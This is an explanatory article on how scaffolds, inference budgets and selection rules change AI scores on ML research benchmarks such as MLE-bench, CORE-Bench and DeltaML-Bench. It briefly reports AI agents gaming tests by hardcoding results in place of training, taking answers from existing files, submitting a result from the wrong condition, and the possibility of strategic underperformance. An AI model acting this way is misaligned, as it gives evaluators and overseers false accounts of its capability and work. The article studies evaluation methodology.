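# How scaffolds, inference budgets and other elicitation choices change AI scores on machine learning research tests

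## What does a score on an ML research test measure?

Tests of machine learning (ML) research measure how well AI systems do the work of ML engineers and researchers, such as preparing data, writing and debugging training code, running experiments and reproducing published results. AI developers use them to compare models and to judge whether a model could speed up AI development itself, which several developers treat as a danger to watch for. The results usually appear as a table with one number beside each model's name, but that number depends on how the model was run as well as on the model itself.

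*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, into a test for AI systems. In one, contestants identify a dog's breed from a photograph. An evaluator copies the contest description and data onto a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU. Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data private, so for most contests Chan and colleagues held back about a tenth of the labelled training data as a new test set. For the dog contest, that is roughly 1,000 of 10,222 photographs.

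The AI system then has 24 hours. It reads the description, writes code, trains image classifiers, checks how they perform and tries again. It must save its predictions as submission.csv in a specified folder before time runs out; a file anywhere else counts as a failed attempt. While working, it can send a draft to a checker, which reports whether the format is valid but gives no score. Afterwards, a grading script scores the file against the hidden answers, works out where the result would have ranked among the human teams, and awards a medal or nothing.

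### The parts of a run

A *model* is the trained network alone. It takes in text (and often images) and puts out text, so it cannot open a folder or run a script by itself. The *scaffold* is the program around the model that does these things. It prompts the model, gives it tools, manages its memory and decides what to try next. One scaffold that Chan and colleagues used, AIDE, searches over a tree of candidate solutions and keeps prompting the model to improve on them. It also stops any script after nine hours, a limit that tables of results normally leave out. The model and scaffold together make an *agent*. Many writers say "harness" for scaffold, but *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" for the search method and "harness" for the software that runs it.

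The *inference budget* is the tokens, time or money that the agent may use on a task. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The 24 hours are part of this budget. When Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1-preview inside AIDE, one pass through all 75 competitions used on average 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, or about 1.7 million and 200,000 per competition. The output can include the model's thinking. A *reasoning model*, of which o1-preview was an early example, is a model that its developer trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. Many reasoning models have a *reasoning effort* setting that controls how much they think at each call.

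An *affordance* is something the test environment gives the agent, such as a GPU, a format checker, internet access or a hint. If the format checker also reported whether a submission was correct, that would be *oracle feedback* and would make the contest easier. Without oracle feedback, the agent has to rely on a *validation score*, which it computes on data it can see, such as labelled photographs it set aside from training. This score can differ considerably from the hidden test score.

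*Elicitation* covers everything an evaluator does after training to get a model's best performance. In this case, Chan and colleagues rewrote AIDE's internal prompts to stress the importance of a valid submission file, and shortened long data previews that would have overwhelmed the model. Both changes could affect the model's score without altering the network.

### The score as a function

One can write the score as

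*S* = *f*(*M*, *C*, *B*, *E*, *R*)

where *M* is the model, *C* the scaffold, *B* the inference budget, *E* the environment with its affordances, and *R* the selection rule, which settles which of several results counts. The function stands for an average, because the same five inputs give different results from one run to the next. Chan and colleagues ran most of their set-ups three times per competition and reported the mean with its standard error.

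The selection rule is the easiest of the five to overlook. It applies both within a run, where AIDE must choose which of its many scripts to submit, and across runs. An evaluator can average over attempts or report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. Pass@k doesn't require anyone to identify the successful attempt in advance. *Best-of-k* is stricter because the agent makes *k* attempts and a stated rule, such as the highest validation score, must pick the one to keep.

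The inputs also interact, so a better scaffold or a second GPU does not add a fixed number of points. A second GPU, for example, adds nothing if the agent never writes code to use it. Changing the scaffold alone can have a large effect. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that one model scored about 44 percentage points higher in one scaffold than in another.

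Published tables usually vary *M* and either hold the other four fields fixed or leave them out. Fixing them is reasonable in an experiment, but the resulting ranking is specific to those settings. Chan and colleagues first compared three scaffolds using GPT-4o, found that AIDE did best, and then ran four models in AIDE. The other three models were therefore tested in a scaffold chosen for its results with GPT-4o, and it may not have suited them as well.

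Leaving the inputs out is worse, and it is common, at least outside ML research. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, compared with 2.2% of the abstracts. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that if a claim about a model's capability doesn't include how the evaluator elicited it, it is really a claim about one test configuration.

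### Four tests that recur

The dog-breed run comes from MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, dropped the community-run ones, and screened the remaining 586 by hand to reach 75. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution for 22 of the competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten for 15, not counting training time. The agent may not label the test data itself or look up other people's solutions. Medal thresholds follow Kaggle's own rules, so bronze means the top 40% in a competition with fewer than 250 teams and the top 10% in one with 1,000 or more. The main score is the *medal rate*, the share of competitions in which the agent's result would have earned any medal.

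RE-Bench comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. It has seven open-ended research engineering tasks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with a METR researcher, sorts them into making programs run faster, lowering a model's loss (its prediction error) and raising a model's win rate. An agent might have to optimise a GPU kernel (low-level code that runs on a graphics processor) or repair a corrupted model. The agent can see the scoring function while it works, so it can keep measuring and improving its result until its budget runs out. On MLE-bench, an agent can only do this using its own validation score. Lupidi and colleagues count 71 human attempts at the RE-Bench tasks, which evaluators can compare with an agent's result. Some users of the data reduce each result to pass or fail,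 as the Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page does, and this discards how close a failed attempt came to passing.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can replicate a research paper using only its text and some clarifications. It uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent writes the whole codebase without access to the original code, and includes a script that produces the results. The evaluator copies everything to a fresh machine and runs the script again, to separate results that the code generates from numbers that the agent typed in. The submission is then graded against a rubric that the agent never sees. Each rubric is a tree whose "leaves" are small pass-or-fail requirements, and there are 8,316 leaves across the 20 papers. Some leaves check whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether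 the output matches the paper. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it. For example, if a branch has two leaves with weights 2 and 1, and only the heavier one passes, the branch scores two thirds. The score at the root of the tree is the replication score. A language model does the grading, because a human expert would need tens of hours per paper. The best version of this judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), so every replication score contains some grading error. *PaperBench* sets no limits on runtime or hardware and only encourages evaluators to report them.

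*CORE-Bench* tests a narrower skill, which is getting a paper's existing code and data to run and then answering questions about the output, such as the test accuracy of a network after its tenth pass through the data. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built its 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which have the same questions but differ in what the agent is given. At the easy level, the agent receives the complete output of a successful run. At the medium level, it receives instructions and a Dockerfile, a file used to rebuild the original software environment. At the hard level, it receives only the README file. A task counts only if the agent answers every question about it correctly. Nadgir and colleagues later went through the logs of strong agents and found 15 errors in the hard tasks, including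 wrong reference answers and tasks that nobody could solve, as well as 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. Their corrected version, v1.1, has 39 tasks.

### Ranking, bounding danger, predicting use

How an evaluator should set the other four inputs depends on what the score is for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed evaluators, makes purpose the first decision in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and says it shapes all later decisions. The guide formally excludes tests of agents, but notes that its practices apply to many of them.

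An evaluator who wants to rank models needs comparable scores. The guide separates scoring from the conditions under which models produce their answers. The scoring criteria and graders should always be the same. Conditions are harder, because a prompt that works badly with one model shows little about what that model could do with a suitable one. An evaluator can defensibly give every model identical conditions or spend equal effort finding each model's best conditions, and the two approaches can rank different models first.

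To put an upper bound on a model's danger, evaluators need the highest score that a determined user could reach, and they don't need to test every model under identical conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to fine-tune the model, set up several copies to work together, optimise prompts and connect useful tools, and to extrapolate from its own effort to the resources of the people it worries about. The assessors gave the developer 75% for this commitment and wanted to know what resources it assumed those people had. METR has published elicitation guidelines for this purpose, which it hopes a small, experienced team could follow within a month. Most published comparisons must have involved far less expert work per model.

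A score obtained with heavy elicitation can be a misleading guide to ordinary use, because most people who use a model will not spend a month on its scaffold. The International Network asks evaluators to approximate real conditions as far as is practical in prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. ML research tests inherently fall short of real conditions, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Their competitions come with clear problem statements, clean data and a defined metric, while working these out is part of real AI research. Nadgir and colleagues call benchmarks insufficient as indicators of how useful an agent is to a person working alongside it, so they ran a small randomised study with human participants to measure this.

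A single score cannot serve all of these purposes well. Tuning the scaffold to one model for a week brings its score closer to the maximum that a safety team needs to know, but makes a ranking unfair unless every other model gets the same tuning time. The tuned score is also of little use to an ordinary user.

### The elicitation gap, and what a failure shows

A model's *latent capability* is what it can do under good elicitation, whether or not a given test shows it. The *elicitation gap* is how much higher the same model would score with better elicitation. In the notation above, the gap is *S*\* − *S*, where *S*\* is the highest score that any combination of scaffold and permitted selection rule would give with *M*, *B* and *E* held fixed.

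The idea is only meaningful if the budget is fixed. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in 5,000, so with no limit on attempts, nearly any task would count as within its capability. Nobody knows *S*\*, because nobody can try every scaffold. Evaluators use the best score anyone has reached instead, so the true gap is at least as large as the one they measure.

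Elicitation can also overestimate a model's ability. If an evaluator keeps adjusting a scaffold until it passes particular test tasks, the scaffold is fitted to those tasks and the score will not carry over to new ones. For this reason, MLE-bench includes seven extra competitions for development, PaperBench includes two extra papers, and CORE-Bench sets aside half of its 90 papers. METR warns that an evaluator may also overestimate a model by dismissing a failure as a glitch and correcting it when it was a real limit of the model.

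A success on an ML research test is stronger evidence than a failure. One success without cheating, under a stated budget, is enough to show that a model can do a task. Showing that it cannot would require ruling out every scaffold, prompt and selection rule that the budget allows, and one failed run rules out only one combination of these. The run may also have failed for reasons that have little to do with ML research. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, some agents opened files thousands of lines long and filled their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Others ran commands that exhausted the machine's memory and ended the run early. A few lines of scaffold code can prevent the first problem. On the original CORE-Bench, an agent could fail because the reference answer was wrong. A model may also underperform strategically. *Restricting the Model, Missing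 the System* (2026) raises this possibility in arguing that a developer's capability evaluation gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A success shows that a model can do a task only if the agent actually did the work. On some of the old CORE-Bench tasks, an agent could read the answer from an existing file without reproducing anything. Failures also provide some evidence about a model's limits, and the evidence gets stronger as evaluators try more ways to get the model to succeed. One failed run in an off-the-shelf scaffold shows only that this agent failed under this budget. If several teams with different scaffolds and generous budgets have all failed, and their logs show the agents understanding the task but still choosing poor experiments, the most likely explanation is a limit in the model.

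## How much does a score change when only the scaffold changes?

Researchers measure a scaffold's effect by changing the scaffold while keeping the model, tasks and permitted budget fixed. The measured effects range from undetectable to a tenfold difference. Several of these experiments ran each combination of model and scaffold only a few times, and some only once, so part of the variation is noise.

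### GPT-4o in three scaffolds

In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MLE-bench with three open-source scaffolds before settling on AIDE. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds that give the model tools to call, while AIDE is built for Kaggle competitions. GPT-4o earned medals in 0.8% of competitions with MLAB, 4.4% with OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE.

MLAB and OpenHands each had three runs through the 75 competitions, so their scores rest on about two and ten medals respectively, out of 225 attempts each. AIDE had 36 runs. The standard errors are 0.5 points for MLAB, 1.4 for OpenHands and 0.5 for AIDE. AIDE's lead over MLAB is far too large to be chance. Its lead over OpenHands is 4.3 points, with a standard error of √(1.4² + 0.5²), or about 1.5 points. A lead of nearly three standard errors would normally be convincing, but three runs give only a rough estimate of OpenHands'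 standard error.

Most of AIDE's advantage came from better solutions rather than more valid submissions. GPT-4o produced a valid submission in 55% of attempts with AIDE, 52% with OpenHands and 44% with MLAB, and roughly 16%, 8% and 2% of those valid submissions earned medals. Chan and colleagues noticed that agents in MLAB and OpenHands tended to stop early, sometimes within the first few minutes, even though they were told to keep improving their solutions for the full 24 hours. AIDE keeps prompting the model for improvements until time runs out or the model has generated 500 candidate solutions, so its agents used far more of the budget that all three scaffolds were allowed.

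When Chan and colleagues kept AIDE but replaced GPT-4o with a better model, o1-preview, the medal rate rose from 8.7% to 16.9%. That gain of 8.2 percentage points is close to the 7.9 points GPT-4o gained from switching from MLAB to AIDE.

In METR's *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both AIDE and Modular, METR's general-purpose scaffold, under several time limits. They reported the best score from *k* runs. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero and a few were very good, so a scaffold can lead on this measure with one excellent run among many poor ones. Comparing averages might favour a different scaffold. Their best-known finding, that the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, comes from the best pairing of model and scaffold they tried. The same model could have scored lower in the other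 scaffold.

### Search scaffolds on newer tests

A comparison from August 2026 again used Modular as the baseline scaffold. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) has 48 tasks built from published ML papers. The agent receives a paper with its code and dataset, and has to beat the published result. In one task, it must improve an image classifier that recognises car models with 76.72% accuracy. A run succeeds if it beats the published result by any amount.

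Moukpe and colleagues tested two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They ran each model in Modular and in their own scaffold, ARG, which explores a tree of solutions, backtracks from dead ends and prompts the model to analyse its failures. For each task, they ran each combination of model and scaffold four times for six hours and, separately, twice for twelve hours, for a total of 192 short runs and 96 long ones.

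In the six-hour runs, GPT-5 succeeded 9.4% of the time with the Modular scaffold and 33.9% with ARG, or about 18 runs compared with 65. In the twelve-hour runs, its success rate was 15.6% with Modular and 49.0% with ARG. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate changed much less, rising with ARG from 24.5% to 30.2% in the six-hour runs and falling from 22.9% to 19.8% in the twelve-hour runs. The drop was three runs out of 96, too few to show that ARG did any harm.

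GPT-5's gain is unusual because it came without extra tokens or time. In the six-hour setting, GPT-5 succeeded more than three times as often in ARG as in Modular, while using an average of 10.3 million tokens and 2.4 hours per run, compared with 11.2 million tokens and 4.2 hours in Modular. Claude Sonnet 4 used 9.0 million tokens in ARG, up from 1.1 million in Modular, and its success rate rose by less than six points.

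There are reasons to be careful with the threefold gain. Moukpe and colleagues belong to the Algorithmic Research Group, which built ARG, and they set its limits on iterations, debugging and time to suit each task. Modular came from another organisation's benchmark, and its developers had no chance to tune it to these tasks. The gains were also uneven, with the median task showing no improvement over the baseline in six of the eight combinations of model, scaffold and run length.

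The scaffolds also differed in how often agents cheated. An audit flagged specification gaming, such as hardcoding a good result instead of training a model, in 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs in Modular and 10.9% of GPT-5's. It flagged none in ARG. The audit can invalidate a submission, but disqualified runs explain at most part of GPT-5's low score in Modular, which would have reached only about 20% even if every flagged run had been an honest success. Moukpe and colleagues didn't measure how often the audit makes mistakes or remove ARG's components one at a time, so the cause of the difference in cheating is unknown.

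Lupidi and colleagues found that whether search beat a simpler scaffold depended on the model. They tested 14 agents on AIRS-Bench, which has 20 tasks from recent ML papers, and ran each agent at least ten times per task, with 24 hours and one H200 GPU for each run. One scaffold, Greedy, searches over a tree of solutions. Another, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes the next one. GPT-4o did better in Greedy than in ReAct, while the Code World Model, an open-weight model from Meta, did better in ReAct. Both models did much better in Greedy than when they had only one attempt at writing a solution. Greedy and ReAct had the same time and hardware but ran in different software with different prompts and tools, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of search.

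### How a scaffold changes the agent's work

Nadgir and colleagues looked more closely at what agents do differently when the scaffold changes. They ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1, using three scaffolds for each model. These were the vendor's own coding product (Claude Code for the Opus models, Codex CLI for GPT-5.4), the general open-source scaffold OpenCode, and CORE-Agent, which builds on a Hugging Face library. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks in Codex CLI and 20 in CORE-Agent, which is the 44-point gap mentioned in the previous section.

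One of the tasks is to reproduce a classifier's performance figure. When GPT-5.4 tried it in CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. The agent searched the web for the paper's reported results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experimental condition. In Codex, the same model ran the code, traced a crash to an overlong file path, changed one setting and finished. Opus 4.6 also found broken links in CORE-Agent, but it replaced them and solved the task, so the scaffold's defect only led to failure when the model didn't work around it.

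An agent can often take an answer from the text that the code prints, or have a vision model read it off a chart. In the logs, GPT-5.4 relied on a chart in 1% of cases in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3% of cases in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. Agents that read a chart right after the code ran cleanly passed 93% of the time, but those that turned to charts after giving up on the original code passed only about half the time. These failures account for much of CORE-Agent's deficit.

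Agents also handled broken code differently depending on the scaffold. They made a targeted repair 82% of the time in Codex and 49% in CORE-Agent. Targeted repairs succeeded in 95.2% of cases, while rewriting the code from scratch succeeded in 67.8%. The success rates were almost the same, at 96% and 68%, on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, which suggests that the gap isn't mainly due to agents rewriting code on harder tasks.

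A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in OpenCode and also 32 in CORE-Agent, but it solved 12 tasks in only one of the two. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that choosing the right scaffold for each task would bring both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 to 100%. They take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve.

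The 100% figure is an upper limit, because reaching it would require knowing in advance which scaffold will succeed on each task. It also gives the model several attempts at each task, and extra attempts tend to raise a score even with the same scaffold. The 12 disagreements could also be due to chance. Opus 4.5 failed seven of the 39 tasks in each scaffold. The two sets of failures share one task, and if the failures were random, they would share about 7 × 7 / 39 ≈ 1.3. Repeating the runs in each scaffold would show whether the same tasks fail every time, but Nadgir and colleagues repeated only runs in Codex.

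The causes of failure are better evidence that the scaffolds have different weaknesses. Across all three models, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from computing the wrong quantity, a mistake that caused none of OpenCode's 20 failures. Of those 20, 14 came from software dependencies that would not install or from repeated repairs that used up the time.

### Do the vendors' own products do better?

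METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) directly tests whether METR's plainer scaffolds understate what the models can do. Sceptics have suggested that they must, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex. The test measures the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need.

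METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals, then takes the top-rated action. METR then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results (a bootstrap). Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. Codex had a longer time horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

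METR also checked whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary time horizon. Judging from the logs, the reason may be that both products are mostly for interactive use, with a person checking in on the work, and these tests had no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to commit its changes if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

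The test was fairly coarse, so a moderate advantage for the vendors' products could have gone unnoticed. METR says its adaptations of the two products are rough and thinks better prompting could improve them moderately. It also thinks GPT-5-Codex, a related model, could plausibly do much better than GPT-5 in Codex, though it doubts that the time horizon would more than double. Still, METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

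Vendors' products compared more favorably with other scaffolds on CORE-Bench, where they beat OpenCode with all three models and CORE-Agent with two of the three. However, the two studies compared them with different scaffolds. METR used whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit each model, because in its preliminary measurements Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The scaffolds compared on CORE-Bench included CORE-Agent, which suited GPT-5.4 very badly. Together, the studies suggest that a vendor's scaffold is a fairly safe choice but may score little higher than a well-maintained general one.

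### A comparison from outside ML research

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the best score for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, was 62.7% with one scaffold, the Standard harness, and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter harness.

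The Standard harness gives every vendor's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two best scores come from different reasoning efforts, so the difference between them is not quite due to the scaffold alone. With both at maximum effort, the score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $17,300 compared with $26,100.

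OpenAI had described the mechanism two months earlier, using an older model. It has an interest in showing that the benchmark's official harness understates its models' abilities, but its explanation is specific. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of deleting old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model needed about a sixth as many output tokens.

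Mixing results from the two harnesses can badly distort a comparison between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that press coverage, including TNW's own, had widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but more than a third of Astra's 99.9% came with the change of harness.

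These games are very different from ML research, so the effect may not be the same size there. Agents on ML research tests can usually save code and results to disk, so losing their earlier reasoning might lower their scores less.

### Real effects and noise

The table gives the main results. The number after ± is one standard error, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark and measure | Model | Scaffolds and scores | Runs per task |
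|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (2024), medal rate | GPT-4o | MLAB 0.8% ± 0.5; OpenHands 4.4% ± 1.4; AIDE 8.7% ± 0.5 | 3 (AIDE 36) |
| DeltaML-Bench, success in 6-hour runs | GPT-5 | Modular 9.4%; ARG 33.9% | 4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Modular 24.5%; ARG 30.2% | 4 |
| DeltaML-Bench, success in 12-hour runs | GPT-5 | Modular 15.6%; ARG 49.0% | 2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Modular 22.9%; ARG 19.8% | 2 |
| CORE-Bench v1.1, accuracy | Opus 4.5 | OpenCode 82.1% (67.3–91.0); CORE-Agent 82.1% (67.3–91.0); Claude Code 89.7% (76.4–95.9) | 1 |
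| | Opus 4.6 | OpenCode 82.1% (67.3–91.0); Claude Code 92.3% (79.7–97.3); CORE-Agent 100% (91.0–100) | 1 |
| | GPT-5.4, medium effort | CORE-Agent 51.3% (36.2–66.1); Codex 94.9% (83.1–98.6) | 1 |
| | GPT-5.4, high effort | OpenCode 84.6% (70.3–92.8); Codex 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 1 |
| METR's tasks, time horizon | Opus 4.5 | Claude Code ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of resamples | not given |
| | GPT-5 | Codex ahead of Triframe in 14.5% of resamples | not given |
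| ARC-AGI-3, action efficiency | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard 62.7%; Provider Adapter 98.6% | not given |

Each CORE-Bench task is worth 2.6 points, so a few lucky runs can make a scaffold look better than it is. When Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex with limits of one, three, six and nine parallel subagents, it solved 37, 38, 36 and 38 tasks. These results show no trend, so a difference of two tasks probably means very little. Claude Code's three-task lead with Opus 4.5 is hardly better evidence of a real difference. The seven-task difference between OpenCode and CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 is probably real, and the 17-task difference between CORE-Agent and Codex with GPT-5.4 is far beyond chance.

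In some of these comparisons, the reasoning settings changed along with the scaffold. Opus 4.6 used adaptive thinking in Claude Code and none in the other two scaffolds, and Opus 4.5 used thinking in every scaffold except CORE-Agent. The two GPT-5.4 rows better isolate the scaffold's effect because reasoning effort is constant within each row.

Error bars can also leave out a source of noise. Moukpe and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling their 48 tasks, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. As they point out, it doesn't show how much the scores would change if someone ran the same tasks again. Lupidi and colleagues ran each task at least ten times, so they can better average out that variation. ARC Prize gives no error bars for Astra, but it tested six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. The lowest score in the Provider Adapter was 96.7% and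 the highest in the Standard harness was 62.7%, so random variation is very unlikely to explain the gap between the harnesses.

### Do scaffold effects shrink as models improve?

The measurements so far do not show that scaffolds generally affect scores less as models get stronger. A smaller effect would be plausible, because a stronger model can compensate for more of a scaffold's faults, as Opus 4.6 did when it repaired the broken links.

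Percentage points are a poor way to compare effects across benchmarks, because an eight-point gain multiplies a score near zero but barely changes a high one. A somewhat better measure is the ratio of the odds of success under two scaffolds, where the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*) for a success rate *p*. Moving from MLAB to AIDE multiplied GPT-4o's odds of a medal on MLE-bench in 2024 by about 12. Moving from Modular to ARG multiplied GPT-5's odds of success in the six-hour runs of DeltaML-Bench by about 5, and moving from CORE-Agent to Codex multiplied GPT-5.4's odds on CORE-Bench by about 18. These figures are rough, since the first depends on about two medals with MLAB and the last on two failures with Codex. They also come from different tests and different pairs of scaffolds, so they can't establish a trend.

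A direct test of whether the gap between scaffolds shrinks with newer models would run successive models in the same scaffolds on the same tasks. The closest comparison here is between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on CORE-Bench, where the best and worst scaffolds differed by three tasks for Opus 4.5 and seven for Opus 4.6. Each combination of model and scaffold was run only once, and reasoning settings were uneven, so this is not good evidence that the gap grew, but it doesn't suggest that the gap shrank either.

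The difference between scaffolds that suit a model reasonably well may have shrunk. METR found no clear difference between its own scaffolds and the vendors' across several recent models. A poorly suited scaffold can still lower scores a lot, as CORE-Agent did for GPT-5.4 and the Standard harness did for Astra. Training might even make this effect larger. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation history, so a scaffold that discards the reasoning puts them in a situation they were not trained for. The small differences among good scaffolds could also come from the test, because once several agents solve nearly all 39 tasks on CORE-Bench, a better scaffold can barely raise the score.

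### Do model rankings survive a change of scaffold?

Model rankings often change with the scaffold, which can only happen if a scaffold helps one model more than another. In the six-hour runs of DeltaML-Bench, GPT-5 was 15.1 points behind Claude Sonnet 4 with the Modular scaffold and 3.7 points ahead with the ARG scaffold. That small lead comes from about seven runs out of 192 and might be luck. In the twelve-hour runs, GPT-5 was 7.3 points behind with Modular, a gap of only seven runs, and 29.2 points ahead with ARG. The whole pattern is hard to attribute to chance, because the ranking reversed in the same direction at both time limits, with a large Modular gap at six hours and a large ARG gap at twelve.

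On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved 20 tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold, fewer than Opus 4.5 (32) or Opus 4.6 (39). It came first in OpenCode and when each model ran in its vendor's own product (Codex or Claude Code). Repeating the runs could easily change those first places, which depend on one or two tasks, but not its last place in CORE-Agent. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was by far the weakest of the three at reproducing papers, while one who used the vendors' products would have found them about equal.

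The order of two models from the same developer was more stable across the three scaffolds. Opus 4.6 solved the same number of tasks as Opus 4.5 in OpenCode, one more in Claude Code and seven more in CORE-Agent. The two models ran with the same reasoning setting only in CORE-Agent.

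## Which parts of a scaffold produce the gain?

Researchers use ablations to find out whether a scaffold's prompts, memory, search or method of choosing what to submit raised the score. An ablation removes or replaces one component and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas comparing whole scaffolds can't separate the components' effects. Many ablations on ML research tests start from AIDE, the scaffold in which GPT-4o did best on MLE-bench.

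### How AIDE searches

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt et al., 2025) treats an ML task as a search for the program with the highest score. The AIDE scaffold stores each program it has tried as a node in a tree, and each model call works on one program. The prompt contains that program, a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores, and a preview of the data. A ReAct scaffold, by contrast, adds every new result to one growing conversation.

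AIDE prompts the model for a new program in three ways, called operators. *Draft* prompts it to write a brief plan and a complete program from scratch. *Debug* gives it a crashed program and the error log, and prompts it to repair the program while keeping the same approach. *Improve* gives it a working program and prompts it to make exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that the effect of that change can be measured.

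AIDE follows a fixed rule to choose an operator and the program to apply it to. It drafts until it has a set number of initial programs. After that, if a program has crashed and AIDE hasn't reached its repair limit, it debugs that program. Otherwise, it improves the working program with the best validation score. AIDE then runs the new program, which trains a model and prints its own validation score. A separate language model reads the plan, code and output and writes feedback on the attempt (*Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*, 2025). When the budget runs out, AIDE submits the program with the best validation score.

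The table shows a short run on the dog-breed competition, with two initial drafts. All the scores are invented, and AIDE has no access to the last column.

| Program | Made from | Operator | What the model did | Validation accuracy | Hidden test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | Draft | Trained a small image network from scratch | 62% | 61% |
| 2 | nothing | Draft | Fine-tuned a large pretrained network | crashed | none |
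| 3 | 2 | Debug | Corrected the image size | 81% | 80% |
| 4 | 3 | Improve | Added randomly cropped photographs | 84% | 83% |
| 5 | 4 | Improve | Lowered the learning rate | 83% | 84% |
| 6 | 4 | Improve | Trained for longer | 85% | 82% |

AIDE made program 6 from program 4, because program 5 had a slightly lower validation score. It would submit program 6, even though program 5 does better on the hidden test. It also never went back to program 1. This kind of search is called greedy because it always builds on the current best program. It can get stuck refining one approach when a different one would do better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is why human experts eventually caught up with AIDE on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, AIDE tended to repeat small patches instead of finding a new strategy.

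Jiang and colleagues also report how OpenAI's o1-preview did with and without AIDE on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 least complex competitions in MLE-bench. AIDE raised the medal rate from 7.6% to 36.4% and the share of valid submissions from 63.6% to 92.4%. If the extra valid submissions had won medals at the same rate as those made without AIDE, the medal rate would have reached only about 11%, so most of the gain came from better solutions. But the comparison adds all of AIDE at once, so it can't separate the effect of the tree search from that of the prompts or the repeated attempts.

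### Better operators or a better search rule?

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) varied the operators and the search rule separately on MLE-bench Lite. Most of their runs used DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and each run had 24 hours and one H200 GPU. They kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy search rule with two more elaborate search rules.

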